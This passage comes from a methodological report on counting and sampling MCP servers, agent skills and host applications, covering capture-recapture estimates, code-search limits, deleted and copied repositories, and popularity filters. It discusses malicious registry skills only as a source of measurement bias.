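The same calculation works for lists of servers. Cohere's collection of 123,069 servers includes 85% of those in MCPZoo. If it also includes 85% of all public servers, the total would be 123,069 / 0.85, or about 145,000. The two collections together contain about 131,500 different servers, so about 13,500 would be missing from both.

This estimate is probably too low, because the method assumes that being in one collection makes a server no more likely to be in the other. But both collections come from public directories, which copy from one another. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, directories are expected to download the official registry's data regularly, for example once an hour. Cohere's announcement doesn't name its seven directories, but there are so few large ones that some are very likely among MCPZoo's eight. As a result,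 well-known servers tend to be in both collections and obscure ones in neither.

The error can be large. Suppose there are 200,000 servers, half well known and half obscure. The first collection contains 90% of the well-known servers and 10% of the obscure ones, or 100,000 in total. The second contains 50% and 2%, or 52,000. If the collections are independent within each group, they share 45,000 well-known servers and 200 obscure ones. The first collection then contains 87% of the second, close to the real figure, and the formula gives an estimate of 115,000 servers, which is 85,000 too few.

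The five months between the two collections also affect the estimate. Growth alone doesn't bias it if Cohere was as likely to find a new server as an old one, and the estimate then applies to May 2026. But directories may take time to add new servers, which would make the estimate too low. Deletions would make it too high. If 5% of MCPZoo's servers had vanished by May, Cohere would have found 85 of every 95 that were left, or 89.5%, and the estimated total would fall to about 137,500. The error from deletions is limited because the total can't be below the 123,069 servers that Cohere found (if all of them are real and distinct), while the error from shared sources has no such limit.

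The result is also sensitive to how researchers match servers. With an overlap of 57,000, the formula gives a total of about 121,000, which is fewer than Cohere already has.

MCP-Eco can help test the estimate of 145,000 public servers. If that figure is right, Cohere's 123,069 servers and MCP-Eco's 78,302 candidates must overlap by at least 56,000, because together they add up to about 201,000. Cohere is releasing its dataset and MCP-Eco is already public, so other researchers could check the overlap. A smaller overlap would show that 145,000 is too low, as long as nearly all of MCP-Eco's candidates are real servers and both datasets count copies the same way.

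Sources that are more independent of one another would help more than larger ones. Internet scans, for example, find servers by contacting addresses directly, whether or not anyone has listed them. The share of scanned servers that also appear in directories would therefore be a better measure of how much directories miss, though only for servers reachable over the internet.

### Tools that no public list contains

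Capture-recapture can't estimate the number of tools that could not have appeared in either list. Many of these tools are internal to companies. A bank that uses a server to connect an agent to its customer database will normally keep the code in a private repository and run the server on its own network, where neither GitHub searches nor internet scans can find it. The official registry does not accept such servers.

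Researchers can find only some hosted servers. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports that Censys, a company that scans the internet, had found more than 21,000 publicly accessible MCP addresses by May 2026. Padilla searched eleven sources, including package indexes, directories and scans, and concluded that none was adequate alone. Padilla confirmed 640 operating servers in four rounds of up to 4,110 candidate addresses each. Connectors that AI companies build into their own chatbots, like the calendar tools described earlier, may have no public address or code.

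A single hosted server can matter more than thousands of listed ones. The software company Atlassian reports that its server, which connects agents to products such as the project tracker Jira, has over a million monthly users and handles more than five million tool calls each working day. It would be one entry among 123,069 in a collection like Cohere's, and a study that needs source code would exclude it. Nearly a third of its calls write data, well below the 65% action share that Stein estimated from downloads. One company's server isn't enough to correct an estimate for all servers, but it shows how much the use of hosted servers could differ from that estimate.

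Agents also make tools for themselves. An agent that has to rename 500 files can write a short program, run it and delete it without publishing it. The large share of shell commands in the logs of GitHub's coding agents suggests that improvised actions like this may already be common.

### When a public count is a lower bound

As with Stein's results, a public count that misses some tools gives a lower bound for a total but not for a share. The lower bound holds only if every counted item is real and counted once, and raw listings often don't meet those conditions. Guo and colleagues discarded 8,890 of 16,950 server entries (52%) as placeholders, inactive copies, abandoned projects or similar entries. The empty placeholders never worked, though some of the abandoned servers may still work.

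Cohere used a language model to judge whether each of 696,291 tools could carry out a whole task from an official US database of occupations, and 2.6% could. It calls this share a floor because its count "can only miss tools, not overcount them". That argument supports a floor on the number of such tools, about 18,100, but not on their share. If companies had another 300,000 private tools, the overall share would be 2.1% if 1% of those could do a whole task, and 4.8% if 10% could.

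Cohere also argues that private tools probably lean towards the back-office work that the database describes, which would make the true share higher than 2.6%. This is plausible, but nobody has counted the private tools, and the conclusion depends entirely on this assumption. The total of 18,100 also depends on the model's judgements. If the model wrongly accepted only 1% of the tools that should have failed, about 7,000 of the 18,100 would be mistakes.

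A study that misses some tools can overcount the occupations that have none. Cohere found no tools for 419 of 923 occupations and concluded that for a great many of them "no one is building anything yet". But an insurance company, for example, may have built a tool for one of those occupations without disclosing it. Counting private tools could only reduce the number, so 419 is an upper bound if the model's matches are right.

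## Recognising agent integrations by their code

A keyword search finds only repositories whose owners describe them in the expected words. Researchers can also search the code for an import pattern, which is a line or dependency entry showing that a program uses a given library. This can find integrations that owners don't mention, such as a small assistant inside an accounting program. But integrations that don't match the pattern never become candidates, so they aren't counted among the exclusions either.

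### Four traces of an integration

Suppose a developer publishes a calendar assistant, written in Python, that connects to an MCP server. It could leave four traces on GitHub.

| Trace | Example | What a search for it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Import in the source code | `from mcp import ClientSession` | Hand-written protocol code, other languages, wrapped or renamed libraries |
| Entry in a dependency file | `mcp>=1.2` in `requirements.txt` | Copied code, packages that the developer forgot to declare |
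| List of dependents | The assistant's name on the GitHub page of the MCP SDK | Private projects, dependencies that GitHub fails to link |
| Configuration file | `"mcpServers": {"calendar": {"command": "calendar-server"}}` in `.mcp.json` | Servers named in a database, in the code or only on the user's computer |

Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software*, searched for the possible ways of importing the Python SDK, such as `import mcp` and `from mcp import`, and found 13,555 repositories. They describe all of these as implementing an MCP server, but `from mcp import` also matches the import in the table, which belongs to the application side. Filters for popularity and recent activity left 470 repositories, and a manual review removed another 191 (41%). Some of these were tutorials or used MCP only for testing, while others had non-English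 descriptions.

Searching for Python imports also limits the population to one language. *Understanding Efficient LLM Serving* (2026) searched for lines such as `import vllm` to find users of a library for running language models, and justifies the same restriction by Python's dominance in this kind of software. That argument is weaker for MCP. *A Large-Scale Dataset of MCP Implementations on GitHub* (Toeppe, Barrak and Ksontini, 2026) found that Python and TypeScript together dominate. MCP also has official SDKs for Java, Kotlin, C#, Swift and Rust.

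Some programs use no SDK. ChatMCP, the application with the approval dialog described earlier, is written in Dart and builds the protocol's messages itself, so it has no SDK import to find. Other programs use a wrapper, a library that calls the SDK for them. For example, a program may import only `MultiServerMCPClient`, an adapter for an agent framework. Tounoussi and colleagues searched for this name as well as for the SDK's own.

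An import search finds servers that define their tools at run time, but static analysis may not reveal the tools' names or number. For example, a server might read a list of a company's online services when it starts and create one tool for each. Shi, Fu and colleagues excluded such projects when they chose 100 servers, with 1,856 tools in total, for *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026). If the excluded servers tend to offer more tools than others, the average of about 19 per server is too low for servers in general.

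### When the dependency file is wrong

A dependency file lists the packages that a program needs, so that other people can install them automatically. It is easier to read than source code but can be inaccurate. *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges in Open Source Software* (2024) distinguishes missing dependencies, which a program needs but does not declare, from bloated ones, which it includes but does not need. Developers often leave old entries in place as a project changes, according to *PyTrim* (2025), which presents a tool for removing them.

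Indirect dependencies, the packages that a program's own packages need, are much less reliable evidence of use than direct ones. *A Comprehensive Study of Bloated Dependencies in the Maven Ecosystem* (2020) found that, in its sample of Java packages, unused direct dependencies made up 2.7% of all dependency relationships and unused indirect ones made up 57%. A researcher who counts indirect dependencies on an MCP SDK will find more of the programs that use wrappers, but may also count many programs that never connect to a server.

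Developers also copy code straight into their projects, which leaves no declared dependency. *Beyond Dependencies* (2024) found that this practice is common. *Ensuring Open Source Integrity* (2026) compared copied code with declared dependencies across more than 57,000 combinations of projects and found that very little of the reuse appeared in the declarations.

Researchers can require several traces of an integration at once, which removes more false matches, or accept any one of them, which misses fewer integrations. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (2026), a study of agents built with the LangGraph framework, accepted a dependency entry, an import or a `langgraph.json` file. However, its candidates were 225,367 repositories with "langgraph" in the README, which excluded any project that used the framework without mentioning it there. A minimum star count reduced the candidates to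 about 4,345, and the code check and requirements about language and packaging left 574.

### The limits of GitHub code search

According to GitHub, the code search on its website shows at most 100 results and does not support exhaustive searches. It covers only each repository's default branch, usually the main version of the code, and does not index every public repository. It also leaves out files over 350 KiB, generated code and vendored code, which is third-party code that developers have copied into their own repository. A project that contains its own copy of an MCP SDK may therefore be hard to find through that copy.

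Researchers usually use GitHub's programming interface instead, which lets a script run many searches. Besides the limit of 1,000 results per search, GitHub's *REST API endpoints for search* describes two limits that are easier to overlook. A query searches at most 4,000 matching repositories. If it takes too long, GitHub returns the results found so far and sets `incomplete_results` to true. A script that ignores this field will treat a partial list as complete.

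Taraghi and colleagues got around the 1,000-result limit by running a separate search for each 50-byte range of file size up to 350 KB, about 7,000 queries in total. GitHub allows about 10 code searches a minute, so the searches take nearly 12 hours even if every query needs only one page of results.

Splitting code searches by file size is older than agent tools. *An Empirical Investigation of Command-Line Customization* (2020) used this technique to collect 844,140 files from 304,361 repositories. It got up to twice as many results from each size range by repeating the search in the opposite order, but GitHub is now withdrawing the sorting option for code searches. The technique also may not solve the problem of the 4,000 repositories, because GitHub's documentation does not explain how it chooses them.

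### Lists of dependents

GitHub automatically builds a dependency graph from dependency files. For a public library, the graph lists the public repositories that depend on it, called dependents. This list looks like a ready-made sampling frame for a study of an agent framework. In *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected the number of dependents for each of 1,575 agent projects.

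The "Used by" number on a repository's page covers only one package, even if the repository publishes several, and appears only when more than 100 repositories depend on that package, according to GitHub's *About the dependency graph*. The dependency graph does not detect copied files or packages whose names the developer sets through a variable, according to GitHub's *Troubleshooting the dependency graph*. It also ignores dependency files over 10 MB or in folders with names such as `vendor`, and by default reads no more than 150 dependency files per repository.

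Bifolco, Nocera and colleagues (2024), in *On the Accuracy of GitHub's Dependency Graph*, tested GitHub's lists of dependents on projects sampled in April 2023. For each listed dependent, they checked whether its own page in the graph named the original project as a dependency. The check failed for 29.1% of 307,369 dependents of Python projects, but only 3.4% of dependents of Java projects. They suspect that when a project drops a library, GitHub updates only one side of the link. Some listed dependents may therefore be former users.

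The lists also omit real dependents. When Bifolco and colleagues looked up the libraries that Python projects depended on, 10.8% of the libraries' lists did not include the project. A count of dependents can therefore be too high or too low. The 29.1% is an average over all the entries, and a single Python project had 97,074 of them, nearly a third, so the error for any particular agent framework could be very different.

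*An empirical study on the accuracy of GitHub's dependency graph*, a follow-up by Bifolco and Di Penta (2025), found errors in up to 10% of dependents and more than 27% of dependencies. Lists of dependents for Python may have improved since 2023, but the error rates are still high enough that researchers should check a sample by hand, as Bifolco and colleagues advise.

### How Majeed and colleagues found host applications

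Majeed and colleagues needed a collection of host applications and first considered Toeppe and colleagues' dataset of 2,297 repositories, which have labels such as client, server or both. They found clear mistakes in the labels. For example, the dataset labels Google's Gemini CLI as both a client and a server, although its documentation describes only an application that connects to servers. The official Python SDK and an IBM repository that contains only documentation have the same label.

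Majeed and colleagues built their own collection of repositories with 46 search queries. Seventeen searched names, descriptions, topics and READMEs for terms such as "MCP Host". The other 29 searched for code such as `StdioClientTransport`, which applications use to communicate with a local server. The queries returned 21,355 repositories. Removing duplicates and repositories with fewer than 10 stars or less than 10 KB of content left 6,994 candidates.

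Two of the researchers then examined a random sample of 68 candidates by hand. Only 21 (31%) were host applications, even though the researchers had designed the queries specifically to find them. The rest were servers, SDKs, documentation and unrelated projects, including a computer vision tutorial. A study that counted every match would have overstated the number of host applications about threefold.

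The same import can appear in an application, a server or an SDK, so no simple rule separated the groups. Majeed and colleagues used the language model GPT-5 to classify each repository from its README and the files with the most MCP-related terms. In a test on the 68 repositories they had labelled themselves, it put 65 (95.6%) in the right category.

Precision and recall are more informative than this overall accuracy. Precision, the share of a method's hits that are correct, was 100%, because every repository that the model classified as a host application was one. Recall, the share of real cases that a method finds, was 90.5%, because the model found 19 of the 21 host applications.

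Majeed and colleagues ran the model on the 6,990 candidates still online, and it classified 1,727 as host applications. They checked 30 of these by hand and removed one that was mostly documentation. Three more had disappeared by the final analysis, which left 1,723. If 1 in 30 of the unchecked applications is also misclassified, about 57 errors remain in the dataset.

If the model's recall was 90.5%, it also missed about 180 of the roughly 1,900 host applications among the candidates. But the test included only 21 real cases, so its result is compatible with a recall between about 71% and 97%, which puts the number missed between about 50 and 700. The test may also overestimate recall, because the researchers had used the same 68 repositories to work out what evidence identifies a host application.

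### What a search for SDK users would have found

A second model, GPT-5 mini, determined how each application communicates with servers and whether it blocks a tool call until a person approves it. In a check of 30 random applications, its labels were 96.5% accurate overall. The model read at most 20 files per question, so it could have missed an approval step in another file and wrongly answered "no". It found an approval step in 37.2% of the applications. Another 18.9% of applications communicate with servers through their own code instead of an official SDK.

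These two results show how much an import search could distort the approval rate. Suppose a search for SDK imports alone had found every SDK user in the dataset but none of the applications with hand-written code. In the raw counts, 1,386 applications use an SDK, 324 have hand-written code and 638 have an approval step. The approval rate from that search would depend on how many of those 638 use an SDK.

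| Hand-written applications with an approval step | SDK users with an approval step | Rate the other team would report |
|---|---|---|
| All 324 | 314 of 1,386 | 22.7% |
| Half (162) | 476 of 1,386 | 34.3% |
| The same share as SDK users (121) | 517 of 1,386 | 37.3% |
| None | 638 of 1,386 | 46.0% |

Of the 1,723 applications, 1,710 have a communication label and 1,714 have an approval label, so the counts come from slightly different groups. If the missing labels took the least favourable values, the range would widen to between 21.9% and 46.3%.

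Majeed and colleagues do not report how the two labels combine. They labelled each application separately, so a cross-tabulation of their published data should replace the range with one number. The two applications their paper uses as illustrations are no guide to the other 1,721, though both fit the upper rows of the table. ChatMCP has hand-written code and an approval step, while NextChat uses the SDK and has no approval step. The extremes of the range are unlikely, and if half of the hand-written applications have an approval step, the error is only about 3 percentage points.

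This calculation still omits applications that match neither the keywords nor the code patterns. Hand-written applications are probably more common among them than in the dataset, because many of the code queries looked for parts of an SDK. If 300 host applications matched none of the 46 queries, the approval rate with them included could be anywhere from 31.7% to 46.6%. The classifier's recall of 90.5% does not account for these omissions, because it applies only to repositories that the queries found.

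### Reading configuration files

Researchers can find connections from configuration files without analysing a program's code. Tounoussi and colleagues collected MCP-Eco's 9,200 entries by requesting twelve fixed file paths, such as `.mcp.json` and `.cursor/mcp.json`, from each repository. They then tried to match each entry to a known server by package name, web address or server name. They matched 5,975 entries (65%), which gave 5,138 distinct pairs of repository and server.

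Tounoussi and colleagues have not yet measured the precision of these matches, and they warn that one of their rules can link an ambiguous word to the wrong server. Many of the 5,975 matches could therefore be wrong, and a ranking of the most widely configured servers could be inaccurate for those with common names.

A fixed list of paths also misses files with other names. Among the host applications that Majeed and colleagues studied, 85.2% store their list of servers in a file, but only 30.7% of those call it `mcp.json`. Another 14.8% of the applications keep the list only in a database. The desktop version of ChatMCP saves its list in a folder on the user's computer, so the servers users add never appear on GitHub. In a few projects, people type the server's address when they start the program, so no file records it.

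A configuration entry shows an intended connection, not actual use. For the agent to use one of the server's tools, a person must open the project in a host application that reads the file, the server must start, any password or key it needs must be present, and the model must choose the tool. The file looks the same whether this happens every hour or never. It may also be an example for readers to copy.

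MCP-Eco can't show how common such files are among software projects in general, because Tounoussi and colleagues searched for repositories with signs of MCP. For *AgentTorrent*, Baltes, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026) selected 40,901 active software projects without regard to agents, then looked for files that configure coding agents. Of these projects, 10,944 (27%) had at least one such file, but only 584 (1.4%) had an MCP configuration. A study that used MCP configuration files to find projects with coding agents would therefore miss most of them.

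Their patterns are also more thorough than a short list of names. For each of 358 path patterns, they cite documentation or source code from the company that makes the agent. They also record similar-looking files that the agents don't read, and a weekly script checks 438 documentation pages for changes. Still, patterns from documentation alone would have missed 24% of the 1.28 million commits (saved changes to the code) they found that credit an AI tool. They discovered the other patterns by looking at real repositories.

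### Measuring precision and recall

Researchers can make detection more reliable by combining signals that fail for different reasons. A study of host applications could search for SDK imports, framework adapters, configuration files and descriptions, as well as `tools/call`, the name of the message a host sends to run a tool on a server. This name normally appears even in hand-written code, in any programming language. Researchers should record which signals each repository matched, because precision can differ greatly between signals.

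The next step is to label a random sample of hits from each group by hand. Suppose a search finds 6,000 repositories, of which 4,000 contain an SDK import and 2,000 match only a description. Researchers check 150 from each group and find that 135 of the first (90%) and 45 of the second (30%) are host applications. The search has therefore found about 3,600 + 600 = 4,200 host applications, a precision of 70%.

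The labels must record the property that matters to the study. Chidambaram and colleagues checked 380 of their 33,319 repositories and judged 96.8% to be genuine projects rather than toys, but this check does not show how many repositories contain an MCP server.

Recall is harder to measure because the missed cases are not in the results. Researchers need a set of known integrations from a source that played no part in the search, such as a survey of developers. Majeed and colleagues took some of their search terms from applications in public directories, so testing the search on those applications would overstate its recall. A set of mostly well-known applications has a similar effect, as in the capture-recapture estimates. If the search finds 75 of 100 known host applications, its recall is about 75%, and the estimated total is 4,200 / 0.75 = 5,600. With only 100 known cases, the total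 could plausibly lie between about 5,100 and 6,400, even if the precision is exactly right.

Baltes and colleagues could also check directly for missed cases, because they had started from a fixed list of projects. They reviewed the full file lists of 200 projects without any hits and found one with a configuration file that their patterns had missed. This suggests that the patterns missed about 150 of the 29,955 projects without hits, and at most 833 at 95% confidence. The patterns therefore found at least about 93% of the projects with such files. However, AI agents did both the labelling and the checks with the same model, so some errors may have gone unnoticed.

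This approach requires much larger samples when the target is rare. In a random sample of 1,000 commits, Baltes and colleagues found only 19 that credited one of the six AI tools they studied. Their patterns had detected 18 of these, but 19 cases are too few to estimate recall precisely.

Researchers can also use known integrations to check whether the applications a search misses differ from those it finds. Suppose 26 of the 75 applications the search found (35%) have an approval step, and 15 of the 25 it missed (60%) do. The exclusion formula gives a bias of 0.25 × (35 − 60), or about −6 percentage points. With only 25 missed applications, the 60% has a margin of error of about 19 points, so the bias could be anywhere from about −1 to −11 points. This range does not include the uncertainty in the other figures.

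## Accounting for deleted, changed and copied repositories

A search finds only what is online on the day it runs. To describe an earlier month, researchers usually take the repositories that exist now and sort them by creation date. This leaves out repositories deleted since then and describes old ones by their current contents.

### How deletions exaggerate growth

Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, measured such losses on ClawHub, the registry of skills for the open-source agent OpenClaw. On 22 June 2026 it had 65,175 listings, of which 31,031 dated from before a cutoff in March. These figures alone suggest the registry grew by 110% in three months. But Xiong and Zhang also had archived records from March, which raised the March total to 33,399 and lowered the growth to 95%. The 2,368 skills added from those records, 7% of the March total, had disappeared by June.

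A repeat crawl of the registry on 14 July showed that another 1,601 of the June listings were gone. In the 22 days between crawls, the registry lost 1.5% of the listings from before the March cutoff and 3.3% of the newer ones. If new tools are the most likely to disappear, many may be gone before a study's first crawl.

Among all the June ClawHub listings, those with more downloads were more likely to remain. But once Xiong and Zhang adjusted for age, the listings with more downloads were more likely to disappear, so the data don't support assuming that only unused tools disappear.

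A tool that researchers fail to download may still exist. For *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026), researchers tried to collect 5,128 skills from ClawHub and obtained only 1,520. They later retried 286 of the failed downloads and retrieved 269. Their software had caused some of the failures by misreading author names with hyphens.

### Timing in Stein's data

Stein read the tool lists of servers created before October 2025 as they stood on 1 October 2025, and those of newer servers as they stood on 1 February 2026. The download figures cover each month from November 2024, but the labels attached to them come from one of those two dates. The early figures therefore cover servers that lasted until October 2025, with the tools they had by then. Stein acknowledges that the method does not track changes to individual servers.

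Such changes could bias the trend in either direction. Suppose a server had 10 tools in January 2025, including 2 action tools, and 20 tools by October, including 12 action tools. Each January download then adds 12 action tools out of 20 to the data, when it should add 2 out of 10. This makes the early action share too high, so the real rise was steeper than the reported one from 27% to 65%. If the server gained more action tools after October, its February 2026 downloads are counted with too few of them, which also understates the rise. If developers instead mostly added tools that only read data, the reported rise is too steep.

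If the servers deleted before October 2025 had mostly action tools, the starting share of 27% is too low and the rise is exaggerated. Even if every missing tool was an action tool, the missing servers would need to have had 52% of the first month's tool-weighted downloads to raise the starting share to 65%. This seems unlikely, though early downloads were so few that one or two lost servers could noticeably change the starting share.

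Stein's data can't settle either question, because they record each server only once and don't list the deleted ones. However, GitHub keeps old versions of READMEs, and a few servers receive most of the downloads. Reading those servers' READMEs as they stood each month would remove much of the uncertainty about changed tools. Finding the deleted servers would require a list that somebody saved before they were deleted.

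Stein's count of servers that can make payments has the same weaknesses. It rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, a 34-fold increase. If payment servers disappeared as fast as ClawHub's skills did in the spring of 2026, there were actually about 65 in January 2025, and the real increase was 24-fold. But some of the 47 may have gained their payment tools only later, which would make the January count too high.

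### Why malicious tools disappear first

An owner who loses interest in a calendar server usually leaves it online, but users and security companies report malicious tools, and registries also look for them. ClawHub began scanning skills for malware in February 2026. It blocks downloads of any skill it judges malicious and rescans active skills daily, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026). A registry that bans a publisher may also delete everything the publisher has listed.

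Sometimes the developer removes the tool. In September 2025 a developer copied the email company Postmark's MCP server and published the copy on NPM as postmark-mcp. The Hacker News reports that the package appeared on 15 September, became malicious in a new version on 17 September and had 1,643 downloads in total. Security Boulevard's *Malicious MCP Server Found Quietly Stealing Emails* (2025) reports that the developer deleted it, possibly to get rid of evidence, after a security company contacted them. A crawl on 16 September would have recorded a harmless server, and a crawl after the deletion would have found nothing.

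The best evidence on the speed of removal comes from ClawHub. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report*, analysed 3,984 skills that the registry had hosted at some point up to 3 February 2026 and confirmed by hand that 76 (1.9%) were malicious. Only 8 of the 76 were still available on 5 February. If all the other skills were still online, a crawl that day would have found a rate of 0.2%. Both rates are minimums, because the team did not have time to check every skill its scanners flagged.

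A study can itself cause removals. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, crawled two other skill registries in January 2026 and confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380. They reported all 157, and the registries removed every one. Anyone who repeats the study with a new crawl will find none of them, even using the same method.

The malicious tools that remain also differ from those that registries have removed. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills on ClawHub between February and May 2026 that the registry's scanners had failed to block. OpenClaw deleted all five after the report. A snapshot therefore over-represents malicious tools that are hard to detect, and researchers can learn little from it about the ones that scanners catch easily.

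### Published, listed and installed

A hypothetical example shows how large the error can be. Developers publish 1,000 tools, of which 30 (3%) are malicious. Before researchers crawl the registry, 80% of the malicious tools and 5% of the others disappear. That leaves 6 malicious tools and about 922 others, so the researchers report a rate of 0.65%.

Only about 7% of the tools are missing, but a third of those are malicious. The exclusion formula multiplies the share of missing tools by the difference between missing and remaining tools. That difference is very large here, so the bias is about −2.4 percentage points.

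Researchers who know how many tools of each kind survived can reverse the calculation. Dividing the 6 malicious tools by their survival rate of 0.20 gives 30, and dividing the others by 0.95 gives 970. The result depends heavily on the survival rate for malicious tools. Researchers who wrongly assumed a rate of 0.10 would estimate that 60 malicious tools were published, or 5.8% of all published tools. The snapshot contains no information about these survival rates.

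Neither 3% nor 0.65% describes users' exposure today. A package remains on people's computers after it is deleted from a registry, as Security Boulevard points out about postmark-mcp. Suppose each harmless tool in the example has 1,000 installations and each malicious one had 100. Suppose also that half of the users of the removed malicious tools have uninstalled them, and that all other installations remain.

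| What the rate describes | Calculation | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|
| Tools ever published | 30 of 1,000 | 3% |
| Tools listed on the day of the crawl | 6 of about 928 | 0.65% |
| Installations still in place | 1,800 of 971,800 | 0.19% |

The last rate can also be the highest. If one of the 6 surviving malicious tools had 50,000 installations instead of 100, about 5% of all installations would be of malicious tools. A regulator who wants to know how often people try to publish malicious tools needs the first rate. A company deciding whether to allow new installations from the registry needs something closer to the second. To estimate harm to current users, researchers need installation data, including data on tools that registries no longer list.

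The download count of a removed package is only a rough measure of how many people installed its malicious version. Some of the 1,643 downloads of postmark-mcp may have come before the malicious version was released, and others may have come from automated systems.

### Copies and near-copies

Copying was common long before agent tools existed. *DéjàVu* (Lopes et al., 2017) examined 4.5 million GitHub projects, excluding forks, and found that only 85 million of their 428 million files were distinct. Forks are copies made with GitHub's built-in copying function. GitHub labels them, so researchers can remove them easily, but it does not label a project that somebody downloads and re-uploads under another name.

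In *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026) looked for copies among 137,470 skills from the SkillsMP registry. Exact matching showed that 20,016 files (14.6%) were redundant. They also trained a program to recognise edited copies by comparing each skill's description, instructions and code. At a strict threshold, 66.8% of the skills resembled at least one other, and 95% of the matching pairs had different authors.

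Zhu and colleagues then joined all linked skills into 56,043 groups, which suggests that the registry lists 2.45 times as many skills as there are distinct ones. This estimate may be much too high, although they call it conservative. If skill A resembles B and B resembles C, all three are put in one group even if A and C have little in common. The largest group has 61,651 members, or 45% of all the skills, and they are unlikely to be versions of a single skill. Without that group, the ratio is about 1.35, and exact matching gives 1.17.

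Copies that an AI model has rewritten are harder to find. In a test on known pairs, Zhu and colleagues' program found every lightly or moderately edited copy, but only 81% of copies that had the same purpose and very different text or code. A standard text-matching method found 19% of this last group. Such copies may become more common among MCP servers, since Stein found signs of AI assistance in 62% of new servers in February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025. But similar code does not prove copying, because two developers who ask the same model for a calendar server may get nearly the same program without seeing each other's work.

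Whether to merge copies depends on the question. Suppose a directory has 100 listings. One payment server accounts for 40 of them, under different names, and 6 of the other 60 listings are for servers that can also make payments. Someone who picks a listing at random has a 46% chance of getting a payment server, so a study of what users encounter should count every copy. A study of what developers choose to build should merge the copies, which gives 7 of 61, or 11%. A study of what users install should keep the copies and weight each by its own installs, because most copies may have no installs.

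Merging copies also affects counts of malicious tools. Liu and colleagues found 157 malicious skills, and one actor used templates to make about 85 of them (54.1%). Counting those 85 as one would leave 73, which is closer to the number of separate efforts, but all 85 could have reached users. Republished copies can also stay online after the original is removed. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* reports that ClawHub removed one malicious skill on 3 February 2026, while a variant under a similar name stayed online and gained nearly 100 installations.

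Before merging copies, researchers should check that the copies share the property they are measuring. Zhu and colleagues identified 22 skills with malware from one campaign and found that most of the close matches to these skills contained the same legitimate instructions without the malware. If researchers kept one skill from each group of matches, the result would depend on which one they kept.

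Tools from the same publisher may be alike even if none are copies. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) covers 3,947 listings from SkillsMP, an average of 4.1 per publisher. If each publisher's listings either all have a given flaw or all lack it, the sample contains only about 960 independent cases, and the margin of error is at least twice what it would be if all 3,947 listings were independent.

### Keeping a record over time

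Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by crawling repeatedly from the start of a study. The right interval depends on how quickly tools disappear. If a malicious tool stays online for 6 days, a monthly crawl has a 20% chance of recording it and a weekly crawl about 86%. Each crawl needs its own storage. Xiong and Zhang's June crawl overwrote most of the records from their March crawl.

For each tool, researchers should record the date, the registry's permanent identifier and the commit identifier, which specifies one exact version of a repository. Names are less reliable because a renamed tool looks like one deletion and one new tool. The commit identifier lets others examine the same version later if a copy still exists. Researchers should also record why a tool is missing (deleted, blocked, private or failed download) and mark the reason as unknown if they can't tell.

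Many tools also change while they remain online. In June, 41% of ClawHub's listings had more than one version. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) reports one skill with 72 versions. Some skills had repeated releases without substantial change, so comparing the saved files is more informative than counting versions.

Removal logs can fill some of the gaps between crawls. OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities, still has a record of postmark-mcp, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), which lists the version that turned malicious. Another record, *MAL-2025-190909* (2025), covers the software company Postman's MCP server package, which a self-spreading malicious program compromised in November 2025. Such logs include only detected malicious code, and a record's date can differ from the removal date.

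With several crawls, researchers can draw a survival curve, which shows the share of tools still online at each age. Suppose they follow 100 new payment servers and 10 disappear in the first month, leaving 90%. Twenty of the remaining servers are so new that the study ends before their second month. Of the other 70, 7 disappear in that month, so two-month survival is 0.90 × 0.90, or 81%. Counting 17 losses among 100 servers would give 83%, because the 20 newest would count as having lasted two months.

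A separate survival curve for each type of tool, such as payment or reading tools, shows whether deletions distort a trend. If all types disappear at the same rate, counts for past months are too low, but each type's share is still correct. If payment tools disappear faster than other types, their share in past months is too low. The curves should start at publication, because curves that start at the first crawl miss tools that disappeared before it.

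Researchers can look for deleted tools in archives such as Software Heritage, which preserves public source code after its owner deletes it. However, an archive may have missed a tool that was online for only a few days. Public copies can also disappear. The GitHub repository that held ClawHub's published skills became inaccessible between March and June 2026, and Xiong and Zhang could keep using it only because they had saved their own copy.

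## Filtering and ranking by popularity

Even without the copies, researchers usually have far more repositories than they can examine. Many keep only those with a minimum number of stars, or start from the most-starred repository and work down. Maj and colleagues looked at papers from the 2019 to 2021 Mining Software Repositories conferences and found 41 that used part of GitHub. Of these, 21 selected projects by stars and only 5 drew random samples from the whole population. *Effective Construction of Feature Database of Fingerprinting Functions for Code-Clone SCA* (2026) reviewed 29 papers and found that the three main kinds of selection criteria were popularity, activity, and the numbers of issues and pull requests.

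Researchers who filter by stars usually hope to exclude toy projects (exercises and experiments), to save labour, or to focus on software that people use.

### Toys and labour

Many GitHub projects are trivial. In a random sample of a million Java projects, Maj and colleagues found a median of only 7 days between the first and last commit. But a star minimum also removes most of the projects that aren't obviously trivial. Requiring ten stars removed 98% of the sample, while requiring at least 100 lines of code, an age of 7 days and 10 commits removed 71%. Since 29% of the projects met those low minimums and at most 2% had ten stars, a ten-star filter would discard at least 93% of the projects that met them.

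Some toy projects also have many stars. Maj and colleagues examined 200 top-starred Java and Python projects that scored lowest on measures such as size and age. They found tutorials, interview questions and tiny interface components, and judged none of them useful for research. Because they deliberately chose extreme cases, the result doesn't show how common such projects are. *FSE/CACM Rebuttal²* (Berger, Maj and colleagues, 2019) describes similar problems in a study of programming languages and bugs that used the most-starred projects in each language. That study's sample included 17 variants of the Bitcoin software, as well as projects with no executable code.

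Researchers have good reason to save labour by studying fewer repositories, and a random sample of 500 takes no more work to examine than the 500 most popular. Random sampling does, however, require listing all the candidates first. GitHub offers no index of its projects to sample from, but its search can sort by stars, and Maj and colleagues think this convenience is part of the reason researchers select by popularity. For MCP repositories, researchers can get the full list in a few hours by splitting the searches.

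### What a star records

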